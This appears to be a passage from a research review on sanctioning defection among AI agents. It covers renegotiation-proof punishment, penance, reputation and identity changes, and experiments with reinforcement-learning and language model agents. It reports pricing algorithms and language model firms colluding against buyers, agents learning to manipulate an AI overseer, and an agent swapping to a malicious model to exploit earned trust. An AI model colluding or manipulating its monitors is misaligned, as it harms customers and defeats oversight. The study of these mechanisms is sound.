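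A mistake by a central enforcer can affect every agent at once. Alqithami proposes keeping copies of the records on several servers, so that the system keeps working if some of them crash. The copies don't protect against a wrong formula, because servers that apply the same one will all identify the same innocent agent as a defector.

The enforcer may also come to serve those it oversees. Idowu and colleagues describe how regulators can gradually adopt the outlook of the industry they regulate, and suggest rotating overseers. They also recommend that the team that tunes agents for performance should not set the thresholds for detecting violations. If the overseer is an AI system, the agents may learn to manipulate it, and it then needs its own overseer to sanction it if it fails.

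Slavkovik and colleagues separate detecting a violation from judging it and responding to it. A monitor might correctly report that a driverless taxi was speeding, and an assessor could then waive the fine because the passenger was having a medical emergency. A hard limit on the taxi's speed would not allow that exception.

Peers and a central enforcer can also divide the work. Idowu and colleagues suggest paying agents a bounty for reports that an overseer verifies. The agents report what they have seen without having to carry out the punishment. But agents may then file false reports against competitors, and checking them all could overwhelm the overseer.

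A deposit that a reporter loses if the overseer rejects its report would discourage false reports. Suppose the overseer confirms 80% of true reports and 10% of false ones, and a competitor's suspension is worth 1 job to the reporter. With a bounty of 0.8 jobs and a deposit of 0.2, the expected gain from a false report is 0.1 × 1.8 and the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.2. Both equal 0.18, so a reporter gains nothing on average by lying. An honest report earns an average of 0.6 jobs from the bounty, after subtracting lost deposits. If the overseer confirmed 30% of false reports, the deposit would have to rise to about 0.77 jobs to remove the gain from lying, and an honest reporter would lose it one time in five.

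## How does a sanctioned agent return to good standing?

Because limited retaliation hurts every agent, an offender and its victim may agree to end it early. Suppose agent A overdraws the two-agent credit pool on Monday, and the rule requires both agents to overdraw on Tuesday and Wednesday. On Tuesday morning, A proposes that they return to half shares. If B agrees, each agent finishes 2 jobs instead of 1 on both days, a discounted gain of 1.9 jobs each at δ = 0.9. But A has then gained a job on Monday and lost nothing, so an agent that expects this outcome has no reason not to overdraw.

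Subgame perfection does not exclude such deals, because it requires only that no agent would gain by abandoning the punishment alone, and A and B abandon it together. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, therefore propose a stricter test. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if the play it prescribes after one history is never better for both agents than the play it prescribes after another. Grim trigger and limited retaliation fail this test because both agents prefer the cooperation prescribed before a defection to the punishment prescribed after it.

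The test is weak because it only compares the courses of play within a single agreement. Two agents that always defect pass it, since their agreement contains no better course to return to. Farrell and Maskin's stronger version also compares the agreement with every other weakly renegotiation-proof one, but in some games no equilibrium passes.

### Penance

*Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme, 1986) proves that cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can survive renegotiation if the players are patient enough. The proof uses punishments from which the punisher always benefits. Early work on this question had claimed that cooperation could not survive.

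In the credit pool, the offender can do penance by keeping to its half for one day while the victim overdraws. That day, the offender finishes no jobs and the victim finishes 3. Both cooperate again the next day. If the offender overdraws instead of doing penance, the penance starts over. The table shows what A earns.

| A's conduct | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Each later day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
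| Keeps to its half throughout | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Overdraws, then accepts the penance | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Overdraws, refuses once, then accepts | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If A overdraws on Monday, it gains 1 job and loses 2 on Tuesday, so it does not benefit if 1 ≤ 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. If A refuses the penance on Tuesday, it also gains 1 job and loses 2 a day later, so the same condition applies. Any agent patient enough to be deterred by the penance will therefore also accept it. In this example, one round of mutual defection never deters A from overdrawing.

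B has no reason to waive the penance, because it gets 3 jobs instead of 2. A cannot suggest another way of using the pool that would leave both better off. Penance also wastes less than two days of mutual defection, since the two agents together lose 1 job instead of 4.

The patience threshold of 1/2 is the same as for grim trigger. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, report that ruling out punishments that hurt both players does not raise the patience required for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

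Penance is harder to arrange in other games, because it only works if it keeps the offender's payoff low while the victim does well. If two firms compete on price, an offender can slightly undercut any fixed price at which the victim would make a profit, so the victim has to choose its price at random. Farrell and Maskin find that the firms can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least almost a third of it. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's general theorem and repaired it with slightly more demanding conditions. The calculation for the credit pool does not rely on that theorem.

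Farrell and Maskin consider only two players. For larger groups, the Linear Compensation strategy of Heitzig and colleagues has a similar effect, because the offender takes less for a while and the others take more.

A victim that profits from penance has a motive to accuse others falsely. Under limited retaliation, B would lose jobs by falsely accusing A, but each day of A's penance gives B an extra job. The agents therefore need a record that B cannot alter.

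### Contrite tit-for-tat

Contrite tit-for-tat applies the same idea to honest mistakes. Each agent has either good or bad standing, and it cooperates unless it is in good standing and the other agent is not. An agent that defects in any other case falls into bad standing, and it recovers by cooperating once.

Suppose a fault makes A overdraw on day one:

| Day | A | B | A's standing afterwards |
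|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects by mistake | cooperates | bad |
| 2 | cooperates | defects with cause | good |
| 3 | cooperates | cooperates | good |

Each agent finishes 3 jobs over the first two days instead of 4, and the error has no further effect. Under ordinary tit-for-tat, the two would keep taking turns defecting.

If A defects again on day two, it stays in bad standing and faces another defection on day three, just as a refusal restarts the penance. With the credit pool's payoffs, contrite tit-for-tat is therefore subgame-perfect whenever δ is at least 1/2, while ordinary tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect only when δ is exactly 1/2.

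*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* compares contrition with generosity through tournaments, simulations and theory. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against strategies that had not adapted to errors, but contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring cooperation quickly against strategies that had adapted.

Contrition does not help if the agents disagree about what happened. Suppose A keeps to its half, but B's private log shows an overdraw, so B defects. A records this defection as unprovoked and defects the next day, which B also records as unprovoked. The two then alternate defections, as under ordinary tit-for-tat. If both read the same faulty log, A's recorded standing is bad, so A cooperates while B defects. A loses 2 jobs for an overdraw it did not make, but cooperation resumes the next day.

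### Four conditions for return

An enforcer can readmit an agent after a fixed time, once the agent has shown that it complies, or once it has compensated for the harm it caused. The enforcer can also put the agent on probation and restore its access gradually.

Some of these conditions give more evidence about future conduct than others. In the earlier example, one agent in ten overdraws on 5% of days and the others on 1%. The table shows the chance that an agent with one overdraw is the habitual offender when it returns, assuming that both kinds of agent behave as before and that all agents can repay.

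| Condition met | Chance that the agent is the habitual offender |
|---|---|
| A fixed suspension has expired | 36% |
| The agent has repaid the harm | 36% |
| The agent has drawn credits for 10 days without an overdraw | 27% |
| The agent has drawn credits for 39 days without an overdraw | 10% |

**Expiry** of a suspension leaves the chance of overdrawing again unchanged, because a suspended agent has no opportunity to overdraw. Nobody has to judge whether the offender has improved, so a competitor cannot keep it out by disputing the evidence. However, an agent may be able to choose when it serves a fixed suspension. If its owner's business closes at weekends, an agent that overdraws on Friday can serve a one-day suspension on Saturday, when it doesn't need credits. The enforcer can prevent this by counting only days on which the agent would normally have drawn credits.

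**Evidence of compliance** works well for an agent with a stable fault, but it is slow to build. In the example, it takes 39 clean days for the chance to return to 10%, its level before the offence. This evidence works less well for a calculating agent, which can comply for as long as the rule requires and then defect, as it can under a warning that lapses.

Ratings from other agents are weaker evidence of this kind, because an offender can create fake identities to praise itself. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines feedback on AI agents registered under ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for agent identity and reputation. Some agents on Ethereum had suspicious ratings that appeared to come from fake identities, as well as other ratings. Removing the suspicious ratings lowered these agents' median score by 15.9 points. The inflation was concentrated among agents that offered real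 services, and customers were most likely to choose these agents.

*Anduin* (2026) proposes to rate agents only on payments that customers have already made, so that faking a record costs money. It uses 157 days of payments from x402, a marketplace for agents. Rating agents this way avoids paying evaluators, whose fees can far exceed the value of transactions worth less than a cent. But payment records provide little information about how an agent uses a shared pool, because an agent can pay all its bills and still take too much from the pool.

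**Repayment** shows that the offender or its owner can repay, which may be equally true of a habitual offender. It mainly helps by removing the gain and compensating the victim. In the two-agent pool, an overdraw gains A 1 job and loses B 2. At δ = 0.9, repaying B's loss in full the next day is equivalent to a loss of 1.8 jobs for A today, which is enough to deter A if every overdraw is detected. If fewer than 56% are detected, A can repay in full whenever it is caught and still profit.

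If the agents can pay each other, repayment can also replace penance. Both would rather cooperate on the day of the penance and have A pay B the value of between 1 and 2 jobs. But the payment must be at least 1.11 to deter the overdraw, so if A can bargain B down to 1.05, A gains by overdrawing. The group can prevent this by fixing the payment in advance at, say, 1.5. Both agents then cooperate, so no jobs are lost and no other deal would suit both of them better.

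A private repayment can hide the offence from everyone else. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, mention an eBay buyer who had a problem with a purchase. The seller sent him a cheque for more than he had paid and asked him not to post a negative comment. Such a payment compensates the buyer, but future buyers lose the warning. An enforcer should therefore record the offence even if the victim is satisfied.

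**Probation** lets the agent show compliance while limiting the damage if it offends again. *SAGA* (2025), a security architecture for AI agents, issues access tokens that expire after a set time or number of requests. Their purpose is to contain agents that an attacker has taken over, but an operator could also use them for probation. A returning agent could start with tokens for a small daily quota and receive larger ones after each week without a violation.

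An agent that behaves well on probation, when it has little to gain from defecting, may not do so when more is at stake. An agent planning one large overdraw can wait until it has full access. To deter this, the sanction for another offence has to grow with the quota. Probation also wastes the withheld credits if no one uses them, so the operator should give them to the other agents.

Experiments could compare these conditions. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* lists "failures of repair" among the risks of agent societies. It proposes testing institutions with different repair pathways, AI models and enforcement methods.

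### Offenders that change their names

These conditions work only if the offender returns under the same name. If agents can change names freely, an offender can skip the suspension or repayment and return as a newcomer. Other agents cannot distinguish it from a genuine newcomer, so they can deter name changes only by treating all newcomers badly.

Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculate the loss this causes. In their model, players meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma, and everyone can see the past conduct attached to each name. In each round, some players leave and the same number join. If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round, but if names are free, such an offender takes a new one.

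"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" shows that players who can change their names can still cooperate if newcomers "pay their dues". When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes defects. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players have to defect in about 58% of these meetings. An offender that changes its name is then treated as a newcomer and loses, on average, as much as it gained by defecting.

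Genuine newcomers face the same dues. The group loses about 5% of the gain from cooperation if a tenth of the players leave each round, and about 11% if a fifth do. Distrust of newcomers therefore does more harm where owners frequently start and delete agents. Imposing dues only after a recent defection would spare many newcomers in a small group, but in a large group somebody makes a mistake almost every round, so dues would nearly always apply. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than dues.

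A reputation market may impose something similar without anyone planning it. In Gatta and colleagues' model, a seller that changes its name starts again with a low score and a short track record, but so does an honest newcomer.

An entry fee would make the dues explicit, and the market could return the money to its members. But a fee that deters a rich company from changing names may exclude a poor one. A deposit that only offenders lose would be fairer, but someone would have to decide who has offended.

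Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary gives each person at most one for a particular setting, such as a marketplace. It signs the identifier without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature, so even the intermediary cannot connect it to the person. Players can then trust newcomers who have such an identifier and distrust anyone who trades without one.

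Limiting each software agent to one identifier is difficult. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that systems for proving that an account belongs to a unique person rely on biometrics or social ties, and that neither works for an agent its operator can easily copy. It suggests that proof of uniqueness might instead rely on fingerprints of the model, statements from the operator or deposits, but treats the problem as unsolved.

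Reid and colleagues recommend tying each agent to a verified human principal and letting other agents see which identities share one. Several endorsements from the same principal would then count for nothing, and a sanctioned owner could not hide their link to a new agent. SAGA prevents agents from registering other agents, so an agent's copy of itself keeps the original's identity and access keys. Neither measure stops an owner from paying someone else to register an agent.

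### Records of updated models

When an owner updates an agent's model, the agent may keep its name but behave differently. The enforcer then has to decide whether the old version's record applies to the new one.

The main argument for making an updated agent inherit its predecessor's record is that a developer could otherwise release a slightly altered version after each offence and start again with a clean record. Another argument is that the updated agent is still the same agent. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) places an agent's identity in its lasting memory, code and unfinished work, all of which can survive a change of model. If the agent's memories or instructions caused the overdraw, replacing the model may not prevent another.

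The argument against carrying an agent's record over to a new version is that the record is useful as evidence only if the new version behaves like the old one. A corrected version would face undeserved suspicion, and its owner would have less reason to pay for the correction. A good record can also mislead. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* lists among its threats an agent that switches to an altered or malicious model while running. Such an agent could exploit the trust its earlier model had earned.

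*ARMS* (2025), a proposal for reputation scores in open-source software, warns against treating successive versions of a fast-changing agent as "a single stable trustee", but also against letting bad agents reappear under slightly changed names. It recommends distinguishing the model family, the deployed version, the software around it and the operator. An operator that often deploys faulty versions would then build up a bad record of its own, even if each version were new.

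*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) offers a way to measure whether an agent's behaviour survives a change of model. The framework counts a difference in behaviour before and after the switch as a change in the agent only if it is larger than the variation between repeated runs on the same model. It uses the agent's own assessment, the judgement of a separate model, and a comparison of the agent's decisions with known correct answers.

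*Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tests whether deployed agents keep to an identity their operators specified. In experiments across several models, agents kept some parts of that identity and lost others. An operator therefore cannot assume that an agent's rules will carry over to a new model just because its name and instructions do.

These studies concern identity in general, and there is less evidence on defection. In Affonso's cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in almost the same share of last rounds, which suggests that a tendency to defect can survive an update. But this evidence covers only one pair of versions in one kind of game. An operator could compare the old and new versions of its own agent on a simulated pool. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overdraws from 5% of days to 1%, it would need about 280 simulated days for each version, at the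 usual 5% significance level.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the enforcer separates the penalty from the evidence. An unpaid fine or unfinished suspension should remain with the deployer, because otherwise an update would cancel it. The evidence about conduct can carry over in part to the updated version. Suppose an agent has a 36% chance of being the habitual offender, and the enforcer thinks there is an even chance that an update has corrected the fault. The chance that the new version is the habitual offender is then 18%, and it needs about 16 clean days, instead of 39, to lower that chance to 10%.

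## Do AI agents punish defection without an enforcer?

Without an enforcer, any punishment must come from the other agents. Researchers have looked for such punishment in programs that learn a game from its rewards and in language models that read a description of a game and choose a move.

### Agents that learn from rewards

In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent that works out how long to punish a partner for defecting. They first trained a cooperative policy, which chooses moves to maximise the players' total reward, and a selfish policy, which chooses moves to maximise each player's own. The agent starts out cooperating. After each of its partner's moves, it estimates how much more the partner gains from that move than from the cooperative one, and adds this to a running total. When the total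 passes a threshold, the agent simulates the game ahead to find how many rounds of selfish play would reduce the partner's reward by more than the partner had gained. It plays selfishly for that many rounds and then cooperates again.

This is limited retaliation with the smallest sufficient k, found by simulation instead of by formula. In one of Lerer and Peysakhovich's test games, two players collect coins in two colours. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If both take whatever they can reach, each averages 0 points per coin instead of 0.5, so a punishment has to last at least three coins to outweigh the 1-point gain from taking one wrong coin. When they trained a new, selfish learner against their agent, the learner learned to cooperate.

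Unlike Lerer and Peysakhovich, who wrote the punishment rule themselves, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) gave their agents no such rule in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two Q-learning algorithms set prices for competing products, each observing only the previous period's prices. After long training, they typically charged more than the competitive price and earned most of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought.

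To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to undercut the other for a single period. The rival cut its own price in the next period. Prices were lowest soon after the deviation, though usually still above the competitive level, and returned to about their earlier level over several periods. In most cases the deviation was unprofitable. An algorithm with a one-period memory cannot track how long a punishment has lasted, so its response has to depend on the current prices. Each pair of low prices leads to a slightly higher pair until the old prices return.

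A threat of punishment that could keep four agents to their shares of a credit pool can also keep two sellers charging customers a high price. A marketplace that makes it easier for agents to watch and punish one another therefore also makes it easier for sellers to collude.

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent fine a single offender, at a cost to itself, whereas a price war hurts every seller. Each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's moves would harm it most, and sets the fine according to that prediction. One test was a public goods game, in which players pay into a pool that grows and is then shared equally. Players that contributed nothing received the full fine. Those that contributed a tenth of their money received 79% of that fine, those that contributed a fifth received 70%, and full contributors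 were not fined.

These fines are proportionate, but they do not escalate. If an offender does not start defecting less, the agent punishes it less often, to avoid paying for fines that achieve nothing. An opponent that can afford to ignore the fines for long enough will therefore largely escape them.

Adjusting the punishment made little difference against opponents that do learn. In the coin game, agents that adjusted their punishment earned a combined 24.63 points, compared with 24.62 for agents that punished every defection, because defection soon became rare in both cases. When Tang and colleagues replaced the trained network with an untrained one, the total fell to 0.01, so fining the right moves mattered far more than deciding when to stop punishing.

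The size of the fine mattered too. In the public goods game, full cooperation required fines of 0.3 units, or 0.2 if the punisher gave up little to impose them. Five players each have 1 unit and the pool triples, so a player that keeps its unit gains 0.4. In theory, four fines of just over 0.1, one from each of the other players, should be enough to deter it.

These agents learn to avoid fines but not to impose them, because the rule for fining is built into their design. This sidesteps the second-order free-rider problem. Most of the comparison methods had to learn when to punish, and several found no effective strategy in the coin game. One method did keep agents away from each other's coins, but it took longer and also had them share their rewards. Rewarding agents for punishing can go wrong in practice as well as in theory. Under another method that did this, both agents ended up punishing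 every move and never learned to collect coins.

### Language models that can fine one another

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) tested whether language models with no training in a public goods game would spend tokens to punish other players. Seven copies of a model played the game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each group's contributions grew by 60% and were shared equally among its members. Agents in the sanctioning group could then spend further tokens, each of which either added 1 to another member's payoff or subtracted 3.

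The table shows the results alongside figures for human participants in an earlier experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
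| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

In a group of seven, an agent that keeps all 20 tokens ends up about 15.4 tokens better off than if it had contributed them. One punishment token from each of the other six would take away 18, enough to make defection unprofitable. Yet Llama-3.3-70B, which contributed as much as people did, gave about 17 rewards for every punishment, and GPT-4o punished almost nobody. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so they don't increase the group's total. The high contributions are therefore poor evidence that these models were trying to avoid punishment or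 understood how to use it.

The design also made lasting sanctions hard to impose. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reshuffled the agents' labels every round, so no agent could follow an offender from one round to the next. The agents could fine an offender immediately, but they could not suspend one for three rounds or punish a second offence more heavily.

The sharp contrast between reasoning models and the others rests on experiments from early 2025, mostly with models released in 2024. O1-preview and o3-mini at high effort were each run only once. The contrast is less clear in newer models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models almost always defected in single-round dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The instructions may be one reason for the different results. Tewolde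 and colleagues told their models to maximise their own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately suggested no goal.

### A punishment option that did not help

In experiments with people, the option to punish usually raises contributions to a shared pot a great deal. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a single-author working draft from June, looked for the same effect in Qwen 2.5, a family of open models. Four agents played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each agent. In one version, an agent could then pay 1 token to take 3 from another. The table gives average contributions in the final round, and its last column gives the largest increase possible under the 20-token limit.

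| Players | Without punishment | With punishment | Change | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 10.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 7.0 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | 8.6 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 4.4 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 7.5 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | 12.0 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | about +12 | 17.0 |

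The comparison with people exaggerates the gap. Without punishment, people's contributions fall to about 3 tokens by the last round, leaving plenty of room for improvement, while the models' contributions stay level or rise. Most of these models therefore could not have gained 12 tokens even if punishment had worked perfectly. However, limited room for improvement cannot explain why every change is negative.

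One reason may be that the models often punished the wrong agents. At 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Only the 32-billion-parameter model clearly directed punishment at low contributors. Teo treats these patterns as provisional because they change direction with model size and shift when the wording changes. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" had no consistent effect on contributions.

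Teo also finds almost no link between being punished in one round and punishing in the next, with correlations between −0.13 and +0.12. People who are punished for free riding often retaliate. But the punishment prompt printed in the appendix lists only the current round's contributions, not earlier punishments. If the models were given nothing else when they made this decision, they could not retaliate, and the correlation was bound to be near zero. The result would then not show whether a model retaliates when it has been told it was punished.

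The measurements may understate how much the models punished, because the software recorded any answer it could not read as punishing nobody. The results also cover only one model family, and the largest model tested is far smaller than the leading commercial models.

### Retaliation after an injected defection

A more direct test is to make one player defect and see how the other responds. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) did this in April with agents using Google's Gemini Pro. Two agents each choose how much to produce, and the profit on each unit is 15 minus their combined output. If each produces 5, each earns 25, and neither can earn more by changing its output alone. If each produces only 3.75, each earns about 28.1.

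The agents began at 5 and reached 3.75 by round five, after one of them lowered its output first and the other followed. The researchers then intervened:

| Step | Opponent's output, set by the researchers | The agent's response |
|---|---|---|
| Defection, round 6 | 5.625 | Raises its output to 5 |
| Concession, round 7 | 2.5 | Returns to 3.75 |

Defecting raised the opponent's profit by about 3.5, to 31.6, because it produced 5.625 while the agent was still restricting its output. The concession, an output of only 2.5, resembles the penance described earlier and cost the opponent at least 6.25, more than it had gained by defecting. Punishing cost the agent very little. If it expected the opponent to stay at 5.625, its most profitable output was about 4.7, and producing 5 instead would have cost it only about 0.1. The test therefore does not show whether the agent would punish at a substantial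 cost to itself.

It also doesn't show what ended the punishment. Yao and colleagues report no run in which the opponent either went back to 3.75 without conceding anything extra or continued to defect. The agent may have been waiting for a concession, or it may have been ready to cooperate after one round regardless. Both would be time-limited sanctions, but the first would end when a condition was met and the second after a fixed time.

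The instructions may also have caused the retaliation. In their sample prompt for a different game, Yao and colleagues tell the agent to match a cooperative opponent and to punish exploitation in the next round. If the agent in the production game had similar instructions, it was following them rather than devising its own punishment. Yao and colleagues do not report how many times they repeated the test.

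### What happens when partners change

In most of the arrangements discussed so far, the agent that suffers from a defection can punish it the next time the two meet. When partners change, a stranger has to do the punishing. Tewolde and colleagues compared these situations using six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. One of the dilemmas was the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the credit pool. They also tested two arrangements that do not rely on punishment in later rounds. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everybody defects and 1 means everybody cooperates.

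| Arrangement | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | The agents meet once | 0.07 |
| Repetition | The same agents meet again with probability 0.8 and see the last three rounds | 0.59 |
| Reputation, short record | Partners change, and each agent sees its partner's recent games | 0.32 |
| Reputation, long record | The record also covers the games of the partner's earlier partners | 0.23 |
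| Mediation | Agents can let a program with published rules choose their moves | 0.70 |
| Contracts | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does | 0.80 |

When agents changed partners, they lost almost half of the cooperation that repeated play with the same partner achieved, even with a record of past conduct. They readily punished defection, defecting in 80% to 100% of encounters with a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they didn't reward cooperation, and cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

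The models did worse with the long record, even though it contained the information needed to tell punishment from unprovoked defection. Without that information, an agent that defects to punish an offender looks like an offender itself. Contrite tit-for-tat solves this problem by recording each player's standing, which can also be worked out from the long record. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the additional history may become clutter, and that the agents had no way to agree on a shared norm for interpreting it. A posted rule such as "defecting against an agent in bad standing does not count as an offence" might therefore help more than additional data.

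Tewolde also cautions that the ranking compares particular versions of each arrangement. For mediation and contracts, the agents proposed designs and voted on them, and one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. Unlike repetition, both arrangements also need something outside the game, either a program that carries out the agreed moves or a system that enforces payments. An enforcer can help even a model that rarely cooperates by itself. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grok 3 cooperated 16% of the time alone and 100% once a manager could punish it, although the managed groups could also communicate.

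Average scores include models that play badly, which users might stop choosing. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by letting the models that earned more become more common. The average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99 in repeated games but fell from 0.07 to 0.02 in single rounds. So against this set of opponents, models that sustained cooperation in repeated games also earned more for their users.

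### Incentives or familiar games?

An agent might punish defection because it has worked out that doing so benefits it, or because its training data contain thousands of discussions of tit-for-tat. The difference would not matter much in a standard prisoner's dilemma, but it would matter to a designer who lengthens a suspension or changes a fine and expects the agents to adjust.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether agents defect when they can no longer be punished. In the production game, Yao and colleagues' agent raised its output from 3.75 to 4.5 in round nine and to 5.25 in the last round, as theory predicts for an agent that sees nobody can punish it any more. Teo's 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it lasted ten rounds, which also fits the theory. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model kept contributing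 as before in all but one of the settings tested. Teo concludes that it retrieves a response suited to the general type of game rather than calculating from its position within the game. Affonso found that larger models do defect in last rounds, so such calculation may appear only above a certain size.

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, show that earlier games can strongly affect how agents play later ones. Four models played a ten-round public goods game with punishment. Some groups had first played shorter games and received another model's summary of the lessons. Groups that went through the full sequence earned 27% less than groups with no preparation. One agent cited the earlier games as its reason to defect from the first round, although the new game was longer and allowed punishment. Another cited earlier lessons in favour of punishing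 a player that had given 10 tokens when others gave 12 to 15. Madmoun and Lahlou note that their sequence began with games in which defecting was rational, so a different sequence might have taught the agents to cooperate.

The models' own explanations cannot establish why they chose as they did. In *CoopEval*, the explanations most often cited the model's own payoffs and equilibrium reasoning, but a model trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma can repeat that reasoning without using it to choose.

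Changing the probability that the game continues (δ) could be more informative, provided that the change crosses a threshold for sustaining cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation under repetition hardly varied when δ was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. In their prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger needs a δ of only 0.5 to sustain cooperation and a two-round punishment needs 0.618, so an agent that calculated perfectly could also have behaved the same at all three values. Their results for reputation games are harder to reconcile with incentives, because the models cooperated *more* when further rounds were less likely.

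Experiments could separate the two explanations by changing either the game's incentives or its familiar appearance while keeping the other the same. The table gives four such tests for the credit pool.

| Test | An agent that responds to incentives | An agent that imitates familiar play |
|---|---|---|
| At δ = 0.6, raise the payoff of mutual defection from 1 to 1.5 | Stops cooperating, because the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67 | Plays as before |
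| At δ = 0.9, inject one defection that gains 1 job or 4 jobs | Punishes for at least two rounds or at least six | Punishes for the same time in both cases |
| Describe the same payoffs as an unfamiliar task | Plays as before | May play quite differently |
| Offer a costly fine in an announced last round | Does not pay for it | Fines offenders as in earlier rounds |

No single test would be conclusive. An agent that always used grim trigger would pass the second test without calculating anything, and people often pay to punish even when they will never meet the offender again. If an agent passed all four tests, its behavior would be hard to explain as imitation.

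The second test matters most for time-limited sanctions. An agent that habitually responds to a defection by defecting once and then cooperating, whatever the other agent does, would deter nobody in the credit pool, because one round of punishment is never enough there.

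## Do sanction ladders run by an enforcer restrain language model agents?

Agents that punish one another erratically may still respond to an enforcer with a published rule. *Institutional AI* reports a direct test of this. Language model agents ran competing firms, and a program warned, fined and suspended firms that appeared to collude.

### A market that two firms can divide

Two firms each make products A and B. Every round, each firm's agent decides how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total, and the price of a product falls as the firms make more of it. Each product costs one firm $40 a unit and the other $50. The agents have instructions to maximise long-run profit. They cannot communicate, but they see up to 30 past rounds and keep notes.

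The experiment copies a market from Lin and colleagues (2024), who found that language model agents soon divided the products between them, with each firm making mostly the one it could produce more cheaply. The price of a product is 100 − Q/2 dollars, where Q is the firms' combined output of it. The table shows what the firms would earn at that price if they chose the most profitable quantities.

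| What the firms do | Profit per round |
|---|---|
| Both compete in both products | $1,444 each |
| Each makes only its cheaper product | $1,800 each |
| One makes only its cheaper product, the other makes both | $1,200 and $2,000 |

Dividing the market is cooperation between the firms, with a temptation gain of $200 and a punishment loss of $356, so grim trigger could sustain it at any δ of at least 0.36. This cooperation raises the price buyers pay from about $63 to $70.

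The ladder in this market is therefore meant to punish cooperation. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that institutions for agents should sustain beneficial cooperation instead of simply maximising cooperation. Cooperation is also easier for the enforcer to stop here than defection is in the credit pool. A firm that abandons the arrangement immediately earns $200 more, whereas a sanction in the credit pool has to outweigh the temptation to defect. A ladder strong enough to break up a cartel might therefore be too weak to protect a shared pool.

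### The detector and the ladder

The detector is a program that applies fixed thresholds to the firms' output, without using a language model. It looks for four signs of collusion:

- the firms change their output in the same direction at the same time;
- their outputs stay unusually similar for several rounds;
- one firm dominates the market for a product;
- a firm concentrates on one product.

The researchers set the detector's thresholds to keep false alarms rare, so it misses some collusion in early rounds. When it reports a probable violation, a second program moves the firm up the ladder.

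| Step | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A public notice, with no fine | The warning expires |
| Fine | 35%, then 75%, then 100% of the round's profit, and at least $200 | A record of compliance, or credits |
| Suspension | No production for a fixed time, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |

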